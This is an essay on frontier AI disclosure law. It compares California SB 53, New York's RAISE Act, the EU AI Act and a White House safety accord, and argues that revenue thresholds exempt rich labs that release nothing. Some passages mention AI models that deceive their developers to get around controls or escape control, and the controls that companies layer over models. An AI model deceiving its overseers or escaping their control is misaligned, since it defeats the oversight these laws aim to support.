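The basic report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, along with the developer's website and contact details. This is not demanding, since much of it would appear in an ordinary product announcement. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outsiders took part in them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes developers publish this information, whereas similar disclosures under the EU AI Act go to regulators.

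Developers must report critical safety incidents, a term that covers only four kinds of event. The first two are the theft of model weights and the loss of control of a model, but only if either leads to death or injury. The third is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or other serious crime by a model, or a model that escapes control. The fourth requires no actual harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

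A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to say anything beyond what it must report. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under any of the three acts. California courts can, though, order a company to pay the legal fees of an employee who successfully sues over retaliation.

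### Research and the market in Europe

Whether the EU AI Act covers a model depends partly on the model's size, but not on its developer's revenue. The European Commission's guidance describes a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video (SCL, *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, 2025). Inkling and Beam are both well above this threshold, which is a thousandth of the American one. The world models from AMI Labs, in Paris, might not fit the description however large they become, because they predict summaries of what will happen next, not text or pictures.

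A developer's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market. According to the law firm Freshfields, that means making it available for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Offering a download or a chatbot is enough. The developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The estimate for Inkling is just over that threshold, but it is too rough to be sure.

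The European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with no revenue could still be fined.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, according to the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts even an unsold model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A lab that only ran experiments on an unreleased model would therefore be exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it used the model to decide which European customers got refunds.

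Writing code and running experiments are harder to classify. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the Act's separate exception for scientific research as covering only models and systems that a company developed and used solely for that purpose. On this reading, a lab that trains a model it plans to sell one day, and meanwhile uses it to write the company's software, could already have duties under the Act. Another recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu supports this reading because it keeps other AI systems that researchers use within the Act.

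### Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. None of the new small labs signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company should control its models during training and use, have an internal team test those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The Accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

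On December 3 the White House said the six companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027.

A missing signature on the Accord is weak evidence of a lab's attitude to safety. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon came to the event and also did not sign. Google and Nvidia have invested in several small labs, but their shares do not commit those labs to the Accord. Some labs would also find the board committee awkward. At Thinking Machines, Murati can outvote the rest of the board, so a committee could criticise her decisions but not overturn them.

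In August 2026 the government also agreed a voluntary scheme with leading companies for reviewing models before release, but it has not published the scheme. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that developers can submit a model for up to 30 days and that open-weight models appear to be left out. Being left out could help a company like Reflection avoid a delay, but it could also hurt the company if customers came to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed.

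According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, Reflection's agreement with the Pentagon covers the military's use of the company's models, so it is not a safety commitment.

A safety framework sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer would do about them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are no longer small, both publish one. The small lab Magic also published one, its "AGI Readiness Policy", in 2024. Reflection's risk ratings for Beam and the outside tests of Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small cover only those models, whereas a framework also covers models that a company has not yet built.

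### A lab with $5 billion and nothing released

A hypothetical lab in California has raised $5 billion and has no revenue. It has trained one model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the American threshold, and only the lab's researchers use the model.

| Rules | The lab's position | What it must disclose now |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, but not large | Critical safety incidents, to the state, within 15 days |
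| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Exempt unless it develops or runs the model partly in New York | If covered, incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Frontier developer, but not large | Incidents within 72 hours, if the act applies to a lab with no presence in Illinois |
| EU AI Act | Exempt while it uses the model only for research | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Has not signed | Nothing |
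| Federal review before release | Voluntary, and no release is planned | Nothing |

The public would learn nothing from these rules if the lab stayed silent. Even an incident report would go only to officials, because California exempts such reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries without the developers' names.

The lab could let outside experts test the model without having to publish the basic report, because the laws do not count access for evaluation as deployment. It would have to publish the report once it gave customers access. If the product then brought in $600 million in 2027, the lab would become a large developer in 2028, since the revenue test is based on the previous year. The lab could therefore publish its safety framework many months after millions of people had begun using the model.

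With that revenue, the lab would also have to send California regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. These would be the most informative disclosures from a lab that releases nothing, but without revenue it does not have to make them.

### Whether revenue is the right test

California's legislators wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Compliance is a greater burden for a small company, since five full-time compliance staff would be a tenth of SSI's workforce but about a thousandth of OpenAI's. Rules that only rich incumbents can easily follow may also protect them from competition, and smaller labs told Nolan they feared the federal scheme would do this. Revenue is also easier for officials to check than the number of operations in a secret training run.

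New York's legislature originally passed a bill that covered developers who spent more than $100 million on computing, which would have included the imaginary lab. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators agreed to replace the spending test with the $500 million revenue test, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. They could have fixed the vague wording she objected to and still kept a test based on computing.

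The dangers these laws describe do not depend on sales. A model can deceive its developers, or thieves can copy it, before it earns any revenue. The computing test already exempts small companies with little money, because training a model that meets it costs roughly $210 million at today's prices. A lab that can pay for that can probably afford $2 million a year to assess the risks and report on them. The revenue test therefore mainly exempts well-funded labs with little revenue, which are often the labs outsiders know least about.

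This argument will weaken as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell by 30 percent a year, the same training run would cost about $50 million after four years, and more companies with modest budgets would pass the computing test. Legislators could keep the exemption for them and still cover the richest labs by counting a developer as large if it had high revenue or spent very heavily on computing. They could also begin with the confidential summaries of internal risks, which would inform officials without revealing a lab's methods to its rivals.

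California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers. A lab with $5 billion would fit that description. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.
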